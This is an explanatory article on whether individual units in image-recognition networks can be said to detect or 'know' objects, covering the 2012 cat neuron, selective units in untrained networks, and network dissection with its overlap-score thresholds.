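# Object-detector units in vision networks and whether a single unit can know an object

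## Units, object detectors and the claim that a unit knows an object

An image-recognition network is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a result such as a label. It contains thousands of small components called units, each of which outputs numbers in response to the picture. Some units output high numbers mostly for one kind of object, and researchers have given them names such as "airplane detector", "lamp detector" and "cat neuron". The best-known cases are the cat neuron that a Google team reported in 2012, the object detectors that MIT researchers found by network dissection, and the neurons in OpenAI's CLIP model that respond alike to photographs, drawings and the written name of the same subject. Network dissection compares where a unit responds with where an object lies in the picture.

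Some of these researchers use the word "know". In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) write that a Spider-Man neuron in CLIP recognises the masked hero and "knows his secret identity". They also write, with the verb in quotation marks, that CLIP's Africa neurons "know" more about Africa than the researchers do. For example, an image they generated to excite a South Africa neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which turned out to be the name of a South African television drama. They have reservations about such language, and worry that the term "concept neurons" would encourage people to read too much into the units. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) also write of knowledge, but attribute it to the network rather than to any one unit.

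Loose usage can do harm because people don't all agree on the weaker claim behind it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) remark in *Zoom In* that researchers lack clear language even to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector whose responses happen to correlate with an object.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer of a convolutional network runs a set of small filters over these grids. Each filter is a block of numbers called weights, say 5 by 5 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 pixel values underneath, then adds up the products and a constant. Sliding the filter across the whole picture gives a 28 by 28 map of responses, which are high where the picture matches the filter's pattern. Six filters give six maps, which are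 stacked to form the input to the next layer, where each filter covers the stack's full depth. The example comes from a 2025 Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues, *Image Classification with CNNs*, which dates the dominance of convolutional networks in computer vision to roughly 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a different architecture, have since taken over, but most of the famous object units come from the convolutional period.

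A unit is one filter together with its map. Its activation is the number it outputs, either at one place in the picture or for the whole picture. For the whole picture, researchers often take the highest value on the map. Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that some researchers call the whole map a "channel" and keep "neuron" for a single position in it.

A unit does simple arithmetic. In a toy example from Feucht and Bau, three units in one layer have activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit in the next layer multiplies these by its weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and adds the results, 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, to output 0.666. Another unit has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, and it outputs 0 because a step called ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. The calculation involves only numbers, so any connection between a unit and an object such as an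 airplane or a cat has to come from the unit's weights and the activations it receives from earlier layers. The weights come from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

Units in later layers respond to larger patterns because each has a wider receptive field, the patch of the picture it draws on. With filters K pixels wide, a stack of L layers gives a receptive field 1 + L × (K − 1) pixels wide, so one layer of 3 by 3 filters gives a width of 3 pixels and ten layers give 21. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster. A typical pooling step keeps only the highest value in each 2 by 2 block of a map, which halves the map's width and makes the response less sensitive to small shifts.

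The patch of a picture that affects a unit in practice is smaller than the formula allows. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, covered small squares of each picture one at a time and recorded how much a unit's activation changed. After the first pooling layer, the theoretical width was 19 pixels and the measured width about 18. After the last pooling layer, the theoretical width was 195 pixels and the measured width about 72, which is still wide enough to take in many whole objects.

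The patterns also become more complex, since each layer combines patterns the previous layer extracted. First-layer filters typically respond to edges and pairs of opposing colours, and deeper ones to structures such as eyes or letters. Olah and colleagues traced one such combination in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, where window units excite a car unit at the top of its filter and wheel units excite it at the bottom.

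The final layers of the network turn maps into a classification. AlexNet, the 2012 network that many studies of single units examine, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer. Their activations feed two layers of 4,096 units each, which no longer have a spatial layout, and then an output layer of 1,000 units, one for each class. Each output unit multiplies the activations from the previous layer by its own weights and adds up the results to get a score. The output unit for airliners might have large positive weights for hidden units that respond to wings and negative weights for those that respond to fur. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the 1,000 results are positive and sum to one. The class with the largest result is the network's answer.

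### Output units, hidden units and what the labels name

The output unit for airliners is expected to respond to airliners, because training ties it to that label. The units in all the layers between the pixels and the output are hidden units. They have no labels, and training shapes them only through their effect on the final answer. When people argue about object detectors, they mean hidden units, because training doesn't specify which objects those units should respond to.

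In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared output units with hidden units in AlexNet. For each unit they generated 100 images that activated it strongly, then asked paid volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. The volunteers answered yes 71% of the time for output units, but only about 22% for units in the last convolutional layer and 21% for the layer after it. At least four in five volunteers agreed that they saw an object for 59% of the output units, against 4% and 3% in the two hidden layers. By this measure, hidden units with a recognisable object are rare. However, AlexNet is a single, early network, and people's reactions to synthetic images are an indirect measure of how a unit responds to photographs.

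How surprising an object detector is also depends on the training labels. ImageNet, the standard collection for object recognition, has about 1.28 million training photographs, each focused on one main object and labelled with one of 1,000 classes. Two of those classes are "airliner" and "warplane", so training on ImageNet rewards anything that helps to pick out airplanes. A hidden airplane unit in a network trained this way is therefore only mildly surprising.

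The photographs in Places are labeled by scene rather than by object. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of more than 10 million photographs in 434 categories of place, such as bedrooms and forests. A widely used subset, Places365, has 1.8 million training photographs in 365 categories. Its labels include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but not "airplane", and a picture of a runway need not contain an airplane. If a hidden unit in a network trained on Places responds to airplanes, it came to do so without an airplane label.

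Training a network to classify scenes can indirectly lead it to detect objects, because objects are good evidence about scenes. In a 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues took pictures that a Places network classified correctly and deleted one object at a time, always the one that mattered least to the score, until the classification failed. In 87% of the bedroom pictures, the bed remained at the end. They also trained two networks of identical design, one on ImageNet and one on Places, and found more object units in the Places network.

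CLIP has no fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together. The image side converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the text side converts a caption into a list of the same length. A batch of N pictures and their N captions has N² possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training adjusts both sides so that the two lists are similar for the real pairs and dissimilar for the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which gives more than a billion false pairings per batch. To classify a new picture, a user supplies some class names, the text side converts each into a list, and the answer is the class whose list is most similar to the picture's. The text side thus does the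 job of an output layer, and no unit on the image side is assigned a class. The neurons that Goh and colleagues describe are on the image side, so one that responds to a written name is responding to a picture of the letters.

### From responding to knowing

Several claims of increasing strength lie between "this unit responds more to airplanes" and "this unit knows airplanes". An invented example helps to distinguish them. A network trained on Places has 512 units in its last convolutional layer, and one of them activates strongly for pictures of airplanes. Unit 150 of a network that Bau and colleagues examined is a real counterpart, but all the numbers and pictures below are made up. Each claim requires something more than the one before, but a later claim does not always entail the earlier ones. For example, a network can depend heavily on a unit that is a poor detector.

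*Selectivity* is the weakest claim. If the airplane unit's activation averages 12 on pictures with airplanes and 3 on all others, the unit is selective for airplanes, even if it outputs zero for hundreds of airplane pictures.

*Localisation* is whether the high values in a unit's activation map fall on the object. In a photograph with an airplane at the upper left, they should fall at the upper left. If they fall on the tarmac instead, the unit is selective for pictures that contain airplanes but does not localise the airplane.

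A unit that passes both tests may still be useless as a detector. *Detection* requires a threshold that separates airplane pictures from the rest. Suppose there are 100,000 pictures, 1,000 of them with airplanes. At a low threshold, the unit fires for 900 of the airplane pictures and for 2,000 others. Its recall, the share of airplane pictures that it catches, is 90%, but its precision, the share of the pictures it fires for that show airplanes, is only 31%. At a high threshold, it fires for 50 airplane pictures and one other, so its precision is 98% and its recall 5%. Gale and colleagues regard the standard for an "object detector" as partly a matter of terminology. The extreme standard is perfect precision and recall, which would make the unit a "grandmother cell". A more moderate standard requires some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. The unit in this example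 fails the moderate standard at both thresholds, because false alarms outnumber hits at the low one and misses outnumber hits at the high one.

A unit's score depends on the pictures in the test. If nearly all of them show white airliners from the side, the unit might score well but miss a biplane, a jet seen from below or a pencil sketch. Calling a unit *invariant* means claiming that it still responds after such changes in appearance. Networks can achieve invariance by combining units that respond to separate cases. Olah and colleagues found units for dog heads facing left and others for dog heads facing right, both feeding a later unit that responds to either.

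Everything so far concerns what makes the unit fire, and a unit could fire in this way without its output affecting the rest of the network. *Use* is the claim that the output matters to what the network does. The usual test is ablation, or setting the unit's output to zero. If the network then confuses airfields with car parks, it was using the unit's output. If nothing changes, either the network didn't use the output or other units supply the same information. Bau and colleagues likewise ask whether a unit that responds to trees has a causal role or whether the match is a spurious correlation.

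The *content* of a unit's response is harder to determine. In most photographs, airplanes appear with other things, such as smooth pale metal, open sky, a runway, or an airline's name in large letters. A unit that responds to one of these correlates could score well on detection and be useful to the network. If the unit fires at a white airship, it has made an error if its response is about airplanes, but not if its response is about pale tapering shapes against the sky. Pictures that show an airplane without its usual correlates, such as a camouflaged airplane in a forest, or a correlate without an airplane, such as an empty runway, give evidence about which description fits.

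Even if something in the network responds to airplanes as such, it may not be the airplane unit. The network might separate airplanes from everything else by a weighted combination of 200 units, which Olah and colleagues call a direction. A single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. The airplane unit could simply have the largest weight among the 200. It could also be polysemantic and fire just as strongly for teapots, so that only the activity of other units would distinguish the two. A network can also have information without a unit dedicated to it. OpenAI reported that CLIP often recognises photographs of San Francisco, yet a search for a San Francisco neuron found none.

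A person who knows what an airplane is can usually do more than signal that one is present. She expects it to fly, and she takes back her judgement when she sees that it is made of cardboard. The airplane unit outputs one number for each position in the picture, and whatever links those numbers to flight or to cardboard lies in other parts of the network. The unit might have knowledge if knowledge is only a reliable response with the right content, but however well it detects airplanes, it is a poor candidate if knowledge also requires beliefs or a grasp of how airplanes relate to other things. Similarly, a response by the Spider-Man neuron to both the costume and the name Peter Parker would be evidence of invariance, but it would take a further argument to show that the neuron knows Peter Parker is Spider-Man.

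## Selectivity: the cat and face neurons of 2012

Selectivity is the weakest of the claims about a unit. It requires a difference between the unit's responses to one category and to everything else, but that difference can be any size. Suppose a unit's average response to faces is only a tenth of a standard deviation above its average response to other pictures. If the responses follow bell curves, a random face will excite the unit more than a random other picture about 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But in a test with 13,000 faces and 24,000 other pictures, the difference between the averages would be about nine times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance. The unit would therefore count as selective for faces even though it would be almost useless for finding them.

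The cat neuron did better than that, though less well than its fame suggests. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012), by a team from Google and Stanford, was mainly a search for a face neuron. At the time, researchers usually trained face detectors on labelled pictures, often with a box around each face. The team wanted to know whether a unit could become selective for faces without any labels. If so, they argued, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them.

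### Training on unlabelled video frames

The team took one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. A standard face-detection program found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 patches sampled from the frames.

The network has nine layers, arranged in three identical stages of three. The first layer in each stage applies filters, which in the first stage cover 18 by 18 pixels. The second pools the filter responses over small overlapping neighbourhoods by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so its output changes little when a pattern moves from one filter's region to the next. The third adjusts for local contrast by subtracting a weighted average of the neighbouring responses and dividing by a measure of their overall strength. Each position has its own weights, whereas a convolutional network applies the same filter across the whole picture, so a unit in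 this network is a single neuron that receives input from a single region. The network has about a billion weights, and training them took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

In each stage, training looks for weights that make the following quantity small, summed over all the frames:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

x is the input to the stage, W₁ᵀx is the list of filter responses, and W₂ is a second set of weights that approximately reconstructs the input from those responses. The first term is the squared error of this reconstruction, so it penalises filters that lose information about the picture. In the second term, Hⱼ adds up the squared filter responses in pool j, ε is a constant inside the square root, and λ, which the team set to 0.1, controls how much the second term counts.

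The square root makes the penalty smaller when a few pools are very active than when many are mildly active. If four pools each have a total squared response of 1, the sum is 4 (ignoring ε). If one pool has the entire response and the other three have none, the sum is √4, or 2. Training therefore favours putting filters that tend to respond together into the same pool, and a pooling unit comes to respond to a family of similar patterns. Neither term refers to cats or faces, so any unit that responds most strongly to them does so because of what was in the frames and how these two terms shaped the weights.

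### Every neuron at 20 thresholds

Le and colleagues did need labels to look for a face neuron. They took 13,026 photographs of faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection and 23,974 pictures of other things from ImageNet. For each neuron, they found the lowest and highest activation on these pictures and placed 20 equally spaced thresholds in between. At each threshold, they classified a picture as a face if the activation was above it, and calculated the share of pictures classified correctly. A neuron's score is its accuracy at its best threshold, and the published figure is the score of the best neuron.

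They then searched in the same way for neurons that detected human bodies, using black-and-white pictures from a pedestrian-detection benchmark, and cats, using 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures from ImageNet. Andrew Ng, one of the team, explained in a radio interview, Public Radio East's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats* (2012), that they had asked themselves what appears often on YouTube, thought of cats, and looked for a neuron that detected them.

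About 35% of the pictures in each test showed the target, so a program that always answers "no" is right 64.8% of the time. That is the proper starting point for reading the scores of Le and colleagues:

| Method | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron, random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
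| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

(The team's text and tables disagree slightly. The cat neuron scores 74.6% in one place, and the best linear filter for cats 67.2% in another.)

A linear filter here is a patch cut from a training frame and used as a template. It classifies each test picture by how closely the picture resembles the patch, again using the best of 20 thresholds. The team tried 100,000 patches and reported the best, which for faces scored 74.0%, more than halfway from the always-"no" score to the face neuron's.

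For cats, 74.8% accuracy means that the neuron classified about 21,250 of the 28,409 pictures correctly and about 7,160 wrongly. Always answering "no" would get 18,409 right, so the neuron classified about 2,840 more pictures correctly than that baseline, and about 2,000 more than the best template. The gain is real, and surprising for a single unit in a network trained without labels. But an error rate of one picture in four would make the neuron a poor cat detector, regardless of how many errors were missed cats and how many were false alarms.

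### What choosing the best neuron does to the score

Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold on the same pictures that they used to report its accuracy. If many neurons are equally good, the one with the highest score probably made fewer errors on those pictures by chance. The usual remedy is to choose the neuron and threshold on one half of the pictures and measure accuracy on the other.

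But luck can't account for much of the score with so many pictures. The standard error of a 74.8% score on 28,409 pictures is about a quarter of a percentage point, so picking the luckiest of 100,000 equally good neurons would typically add only about one point. The comparisons in the table also benefited from selection. A similar search found the best neuron with random weights, which still reached only 66.0% for cats.

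Selection matters more for how to interpret the score, which describes one exceptional neuron and not how a typical neuron in the network responds. *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, by Coates, Karpathy and Ng, gives an idea of how exceptional such units can be. They trained a simpler system on 57 million small patches from YouTube thumbnails, again without labels, and obtained 150,000 features in its upper filter layer. When they tested each feature on a labelled set of faces and other pictures, only a handful were good face detectors. The best scored 86% on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 77% for a linear filter trained with labels. Neither study used labels in training, but both used a great many to find the best detectors, and researchers could not have identified the cat neuron without them.

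The cat and non-cat test pictures came from different collections, as did the face and non-face pictures. Photographs in different collections tend to differ in framing and background, so a neuron could also owe some of its accuracy to those differences. A test on cats from a new source would help rule this out, but Le and colleagues report none.

### Removing the faces, and moving them

Le and colleagues tested whether the face neuron's accuracy depended on the faces in the training frames. They used a face-detection program to find and remove every frame with at least one face, then retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy on the face test fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best linear filter.

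This is the best evidence in the study that the network learned something from faces in particular, but much of the score doesn't depend on them. Training on frames without detected faces still raised the best neuron's score from 67.0% with random weights to 72.5%. Of the 14.7 points that training added, about 5.5 came from learning about pictures in general and 9.2 depended on the frames with faces. Those 9.2 points may not all be due to faces, because removing a frame with a face usually also removes hair, a neck and shoulders.

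The team also tested whether the face neuron kept responding when a face changed size, moved or turned. They altered 10 face pictures to test size and position, and used 10 sequences of heads rotating in three dimensions to test turning. They plotted the neuron's average response and concluded that the neuron was robust to all three changes. Ten is few compared with the 37,000 pictures in the main test, and an average can stay high even when the response to one or two faces drops sharply. The team reports no such tests for cats or bodies, although they conclude that all three neurons have this kind of invariance.

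### The synthesised cat and the newspapers

Much of the cat neuron's fame comes from a picture that looks like a cat's face. Le and colleagues made it by searching for the input that would give the neuron its highest output. At each step, the search calculated how changing each pixel would affect the output, then adjusted the pixels to raise it. The search also kept the sum of the squared pixel values at 1, because otherwise it could have kept raising the output just by increasing the contrast.

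Unlike the accuracy score, the picture shows that the neuron's preferred input has a cat-like arrangement, which would be an odd coincidence if the neuron were merely picking up differences between two photograph collections. But this is a single input at the extreme of the neuron's range, and it doesn't show how the neuron's responses to ordinary photographs compare. A neuron whose preferred input looks like a cat could still respond more to many dogs than to many cats. Le and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck on an input that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall. They therefore also looked at the test pictures that excited each neuron most, but those too come only from the top of the range.

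The researchers made the cat picture by running a search on a neuron that they had already selected with labelled cats, but newspaper readers got a different impression. Markoff (2012) broke the story in *The New York Times* with *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, which ran under a picture captioned as a cat that the network "taught itself to recognize". In the version that the *Taipei Times* (2012) reprinted, "Google's brain" assembled the "dreamlike" image itself after seeing millions of pictures.

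News coverage also left out the context for the accuracy figures. BBC's *Google computer works out how to spot cats* reported that the network could spot a cat after three days but gave no figures. Clark, in *Google's Artificial Brain Learns to Find Cat Videos*, gave the figures for faces, bodies and cats but omitted the 64.8% that always answering "no" would score, which makes the 74.8% for cats look far more impressive than it is. Clark also wrote that the network still identified objects on backgrounds designed to disorientate it, but the study doesn't include such a test.

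Some of the overstatement came from the researchers. On the radio, Ng said they had looked for a neuron that would respond strongly "only to a picture of a cat" and had found one. The 7,160 errors don't fit that description. Jeff Dean, who led the Google side of the work, told *The New York Times* that the system "basically invented the concept of a cat". Dean and Ng were a little more careful in their announcement on Google's blog, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (2012), where they wrote that one neuron "learned to respond strongly" to pictures of cats. Ng was also cautious about biology, and called the comparison between the network's parameters and synapses "loose and frankly awful".

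Several reports conflated the cat neuron with a separate ImageNet result that does not measure what the neuron does. In that experiment, Le and colleagues first trained a network without labels, then added output units and trained the whole network with labels on about 22,000 categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with a previous best of 9.3%. The same design reached 13.6% without the unlabelled training, so most of the improvement over earlier systems did not come from learning without labels.

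By October, Scientific American had run a humorous column headlined *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats*. Others had already objected to such language. Jacobs (2012) proposed replacing "taught itself to recognize cats" with a sentence saying that software the researchers had written worked better than they expected. The blog post *Google Brain* (2012) went further and denied that the network had learned to recognise cats at all, since it has no concept of what the pictures represent. That denial also goes beyond the evidence. A neuron that beats every simple baseline by seven points is picking up something about cat pictures, and accuracy scores can't show whether recognition requires a concept.

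### Selective units in networks that have learned nothing

In the face test of Le and colleagues, the best neuron in the network with random weights scored 67.0%. That is only 2.2 points better than always answering "no", but it amounts to about 800 more pictures sorted correctly out of 37,000, too many to be chance. At least one neuron was therefore slightly selective for the faces in that test before any training.

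Baek, Song and colleagues studied such units directly in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021). They filled the convolutional layers of AlexNet with random weights and showed it grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, with the categories matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted each position in each feature map as a separate unit, which gives 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. On average, about 250 of these responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. The team used a significance threshold of one in a thousand without correcting for the number of units tested, but at most about 43 units would pass it by chance.

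Baek and colleagues then checked whether these units were responding to something trivial. The units responded less to scrambled faces and to distorted pictures that kept a face's texture but lost its layout, so eyes or skin alone were not enough. They responded more to faces than to other objects in four new sets of face pictures, including computer-generated ones, and still did so after moderate changes in size, position and rotation. A simple classifier trained with labelled pictures on the output of just one of these units distinguished faces from other objects better than chance.

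Random weights can produce face units because random filters combine in a huge number of ways, and some combinations happen to suit a simple, distinctive layout like that of a face. The face units were almost absent from the first two layers and became more common in the later ones, which suggests that a unit needs several rounds of filtering before it can favour a whole face. Baek and colleagues also tested the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39 of them, including the gazania, a flower. Classes whose pictures produced tightly clustered responses in the network tended to have more selective units.

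Training on ImageNet pictures with the recognisable faces removed made the remaining face units less selective. So did training on the full ImageNet collection, which contains faces but has no face label. Selectivity rose only when the team added face pictures to the training, and even then there were fewer face units than before training.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, dispute that untrained networks robustly have units of this kind. They required a unit to respond more to its preferred category than to each of five others, by a far larger margin than Baek and colleagues had required. A unit with no preference would have less than a one in a hundred billion chance of passing even one of these comparisons. Trained networks of many designs had face, body and scene units that met this standard and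 kept their preference on a new set of pictures. None of 20 untrained networks had units that met it for all three categories, and several had no units that met it at all. With a much lower threshold, some units in the untrained networks did count as selective, but their preferences were not consistent on new pictures.

The two teams disagree about whether weak selectivity in untrained networks carries over to new pictures. Because they used different pictures and comparison categories, the question remains open. Part of the dispute is about how much more strongly a unit must respond to one category than to others to count as selective. Dipani and Ratan Murty point out that the usual definition covers both a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to everything but slightly more to faces. They also tested the same trained networks with two standard sets of pictures and found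 very different face-selective units with each, so a unit can count as face-selective on one set but not the other.

Both teams found units in untrained networks that pass a lenient test, so passing such a test doesn't show that a network learned anything about faces. Evidence of learning has to come from comparing the trained network with the same network before training, or after training on pictures without the object. Le and colleagues made both comparisons for faces. For cats they made only the first, in which training raised the best score from 66.0% to 74.8%. The face experiment suggests that some of this 8.8-point gain would have remained if they had trained the network on frames without cats.

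## Matching a unit to an object's place in the image: network dissection

The cat neuron's accuracy score is based on one number per picture, so it can't show which part of the picture raised that number. In their 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues tested localisation by showing people the patches of pictures that excited each unit. By 2017, much the same MIT team had replaced the people with a calculation they called network dissection.

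### Naming the patches by eye

Zhou and colleagues studied an object network trained on ImageNet and a scene network trained on 205 Places categories. For each unit, they took the 60 pictures that activated it most and marked the region of each picture where it responded strongly. Paid workers then named the theme of the 60 regions in their own words, struck out the pictures that didn't fit, and sorted the theme into one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. A unit's precision was the share of pictures the workers kept. It was 96% for a unit labelled "legs", 84% for "lamps" and 54% for "shrubs". To compare the types of theme across layers, the team used only units with precision above 75%, about 60% of the units in each layer.

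In *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of slides from a later talk, Zhou counts 151 object detectors among the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, and 59 in the same layer of the object network. The 2014 article mentions 115 units in the scene network that don't detect objects, which leaves 141. Both counts define objects broadly, since the team's list of detected classes includes grass, floor, sky and river. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had new raters check people's descriptions of the units in a scene network of this design. The raters accepted the descriptions of 194 units, of which 114 were described as objects and the rest as scenes, textures, parts, colours or materials.

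Even the lowest of these counts is nearly twice the object network's 59, although only the object network was trained with object labels. The kinds of object detected suggest that these units formed because they helped to identify scenes. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units detecting an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the best single clue to a type of scene, but at only 0.54 with how common it was in the pictures. Useful objects often had several units, including 15 for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, and each lamp unit favoured a particular kind of lamp.

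Like the pictures that most activated the cat neuron, these 60 are only the ones that produce a unit's strongest responses, so a "lamp" unit might still not respond to most lamps. Labelling by hand also becomes impractical for newer networks with many more layers and units.

### How dissection scores a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection* (2017), treat each unit as if it were a program for outlining one kind of thing, and measure how well it does so. They needed pictures in which people had already outlined many kinds of thing, so they merged five existing collections into one called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and whole scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

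The network processes every picture in the collection, and the researchers record each unit's map. They pool all of a unit's values, from every position in every picture, and set a threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. The 2020 version of the method uses the top 1%. The threshold differs from unit to unit, but every unit is active on the same small share of positions. The maps are much coarser than the pictures. VGG-16, for example, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, but the maps in its last convolutional layer have only 14 by 14 positions. The researchers therefore enlarge each map to the size of the picture, filling in values between the original positions, and mark every pixel above the threshold as active.

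They then compare the active region with the outlines of each concept. For unit *u* and concept *c*, the overlap score is

IoU(u, c) = Σ |A(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |A(x) ∪ L(x)|

A(x) is the set of active pixels in picture x, L(x) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the pictures. (In the 2017 version, the sums leave out pictures with no labels of the concept's type. For a texture, they leave out pictures with no labelled textures.) Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 pixels, airplanes cover 20,000, and 3,000 pixels are in both sets. Together the sets cover 27,000 pixels, so the score is 3,000 / 27,000, or about 11%. Activity outside airplanes lowers the score, and so does missing any part of an airplane.

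Finally, each unit gets its highest-scoring concept as a label, and counts as a detector if that score is above 4%. A unit that scores above 4% for several concepts still gets only one label.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, who saw 15 pictures with the active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of the dissection labels and 91% of human-written labels. For the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the dissection labels, partly because Broden has few words for simple visual patterns. When the team dissected a network repeatedly during training, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps, so these detectors were learned, unlike the weakly selective units in untrained networks.

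### Fifty-one object classes and an airplane unit

The best-known results come from the 2020 study, in which Bau and colleagues dissected a VGG-16 network trained on the 365 scene categories of Places. They expanded the list to 1,825 concepts. They used outlines from a segmentation model, a separate network that labels every pixel, instead of human outlines, so they could test the units on scene photographs that nobody had outlined by hand.

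The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours with scores above 4%. A layer two steps earlier matched fewer object classes (28) but slightly more parts (25). The number of matching units is higher than the number of concepts because some concepts, including "airplane" and "head", had more than one unit.

Unit 150 matched airplanes with an overlap score of 9.0%, although the network had no airplane label in training. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet by labelling a picture "airplane" if the highest value on the unit's map was above 23.4. This separated the airliner and warplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane pictures that exceed the threshold and the share of other pictures that don't, so guessing would give 50%.

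This is better evidence than the cat neuron's score in one respect. The airplane pictures and the others come from the same collection, so differences between collections can't explain the result. But the test uses only the height of the map's peak, not its location. The evidence that unit 150 responds at the airplane's location is the 9.0% score, which looks very poor to many readers.

### Whether the scores are too low

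Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the detailed results of network dissection are less impressive than the story told about them. Among the examples in the 2017 article, the highest overlap is only 29.3%, for a train unit in a ResNet, a much deeper type of network. He calls the 4% cut-off "surprisingly low" and objects that nobody explained the choice. Only a small fraction of the ResNet's units pass even this cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts on the list match any unit.

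Overlap scores are harsher than they look. Two regions of equal size that share nearly half their area score only 30%. The fixed threshold also limits what a unit can achieve. Let *a* be the share of all positions where the unit is active, *c* the share that the object covers, and *o* the share where both are true. The score is then

IoU = o / (a + c − o)

and *o* can't be larger than *a* or *c*. In the 2020 study, *a* is always 1%. If the object covers 5% of positions, the best possible unit is active only on the object, and its score is 1 / 5, or 20%. If the unit's activity has nothing to do with the object, *o* is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, and the score is 0.05 / 5.95, or about 0.8%. A score of 9% would therefore be more than ten times the chance level and almost half the maximum.

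The picture changes with the size and frequency of the object. The table gives the results of the same calculation for a unit that is active on 1% of positions:

| Share of positions the object covers | Score by chance | Highest possible score | Share of active area on the object at a score of 4% | The same at a score of 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 100% | 8% | 17% |
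| 5% | 0.8% | 20% | 23% | 50% |
| 25% | 1.0% | 4% | 100% | impossible |

How well unit 150 finds airplanes, for a given score, therefore depends on how much of the image area airplanes cover. If they cover 0.1% of positions, the 1% threshold makes the unit active on ten times the airplanes' total area, so at least nine tenths of its active area must fall elsewhere. A score of 9% would then be close to the maximum, and the unit would be active on about 91% of the airplane area. If airplanes cover 1% of positions, the same score means the unit misses about five sixths of the airplane area and about five sixths of its active area falls outside the airplanes.

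Two other comparisons suggest that a unit's overlap shouldn't be judged against 100%. The segmentation model that supplied the outlines in 2020 was trained specifically to outline things, and its average overlap with human outlines was 23.4% for objects. A unit can also find an object without covering it. In their 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues measured both overlap and average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, for some of their units. Their bed unit had an overlap of 24.6% and an average precision of 81.1%. A billiard-table unit had an overlap of only 3.2%, too low to pass the later cut-off, but an average precision of 42.6%.

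So a unit can localise an object well and still have a low score, and most of the scores above 4% are well above chance. But the calculation doesn't justify the cut-off. At a score of 4%, anywhere from 4% to 100% of a unit's activity could fall on the object, and a unit that perfectly tracked something covering more than a quarter of all positions would fall below the cut-off. Bau and colleagues defended the cut-off in 2017 by saying that other values leave the ranking of networks unchanged. That justifies using it to compare networks, which was their main purpose, but not calling a particular unit with a score of 5% a detector.

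The chance levels in the table also apply to a single concept chosen in advance. Dissection picks the best match from over a thousand concepts, so a unit's match should be compared with the best match an arbitrary unit would get. The 2017 team came close to this comparison by randomly mixing the units of a layer, which cut the number of matched concepts by 80%. The cut-off therefore excludes most accidental matches, but not all.

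### Many units for one concept, and concepts missing from the list

Freiesleben also notes that most matched concepts have many units, with up to 37 for "airplane" in the ResNet. All 37 could respond on airplanes, so this isn't evidence against localisation. But if each responds to a certain kind or view of airplane, as the lamp units seem to do with lamps, then "airplane detector" is too broad a name for any one of them. The overlap score can't distinguish this case from 37 units that are all imperfect detectors of airplanes in general.

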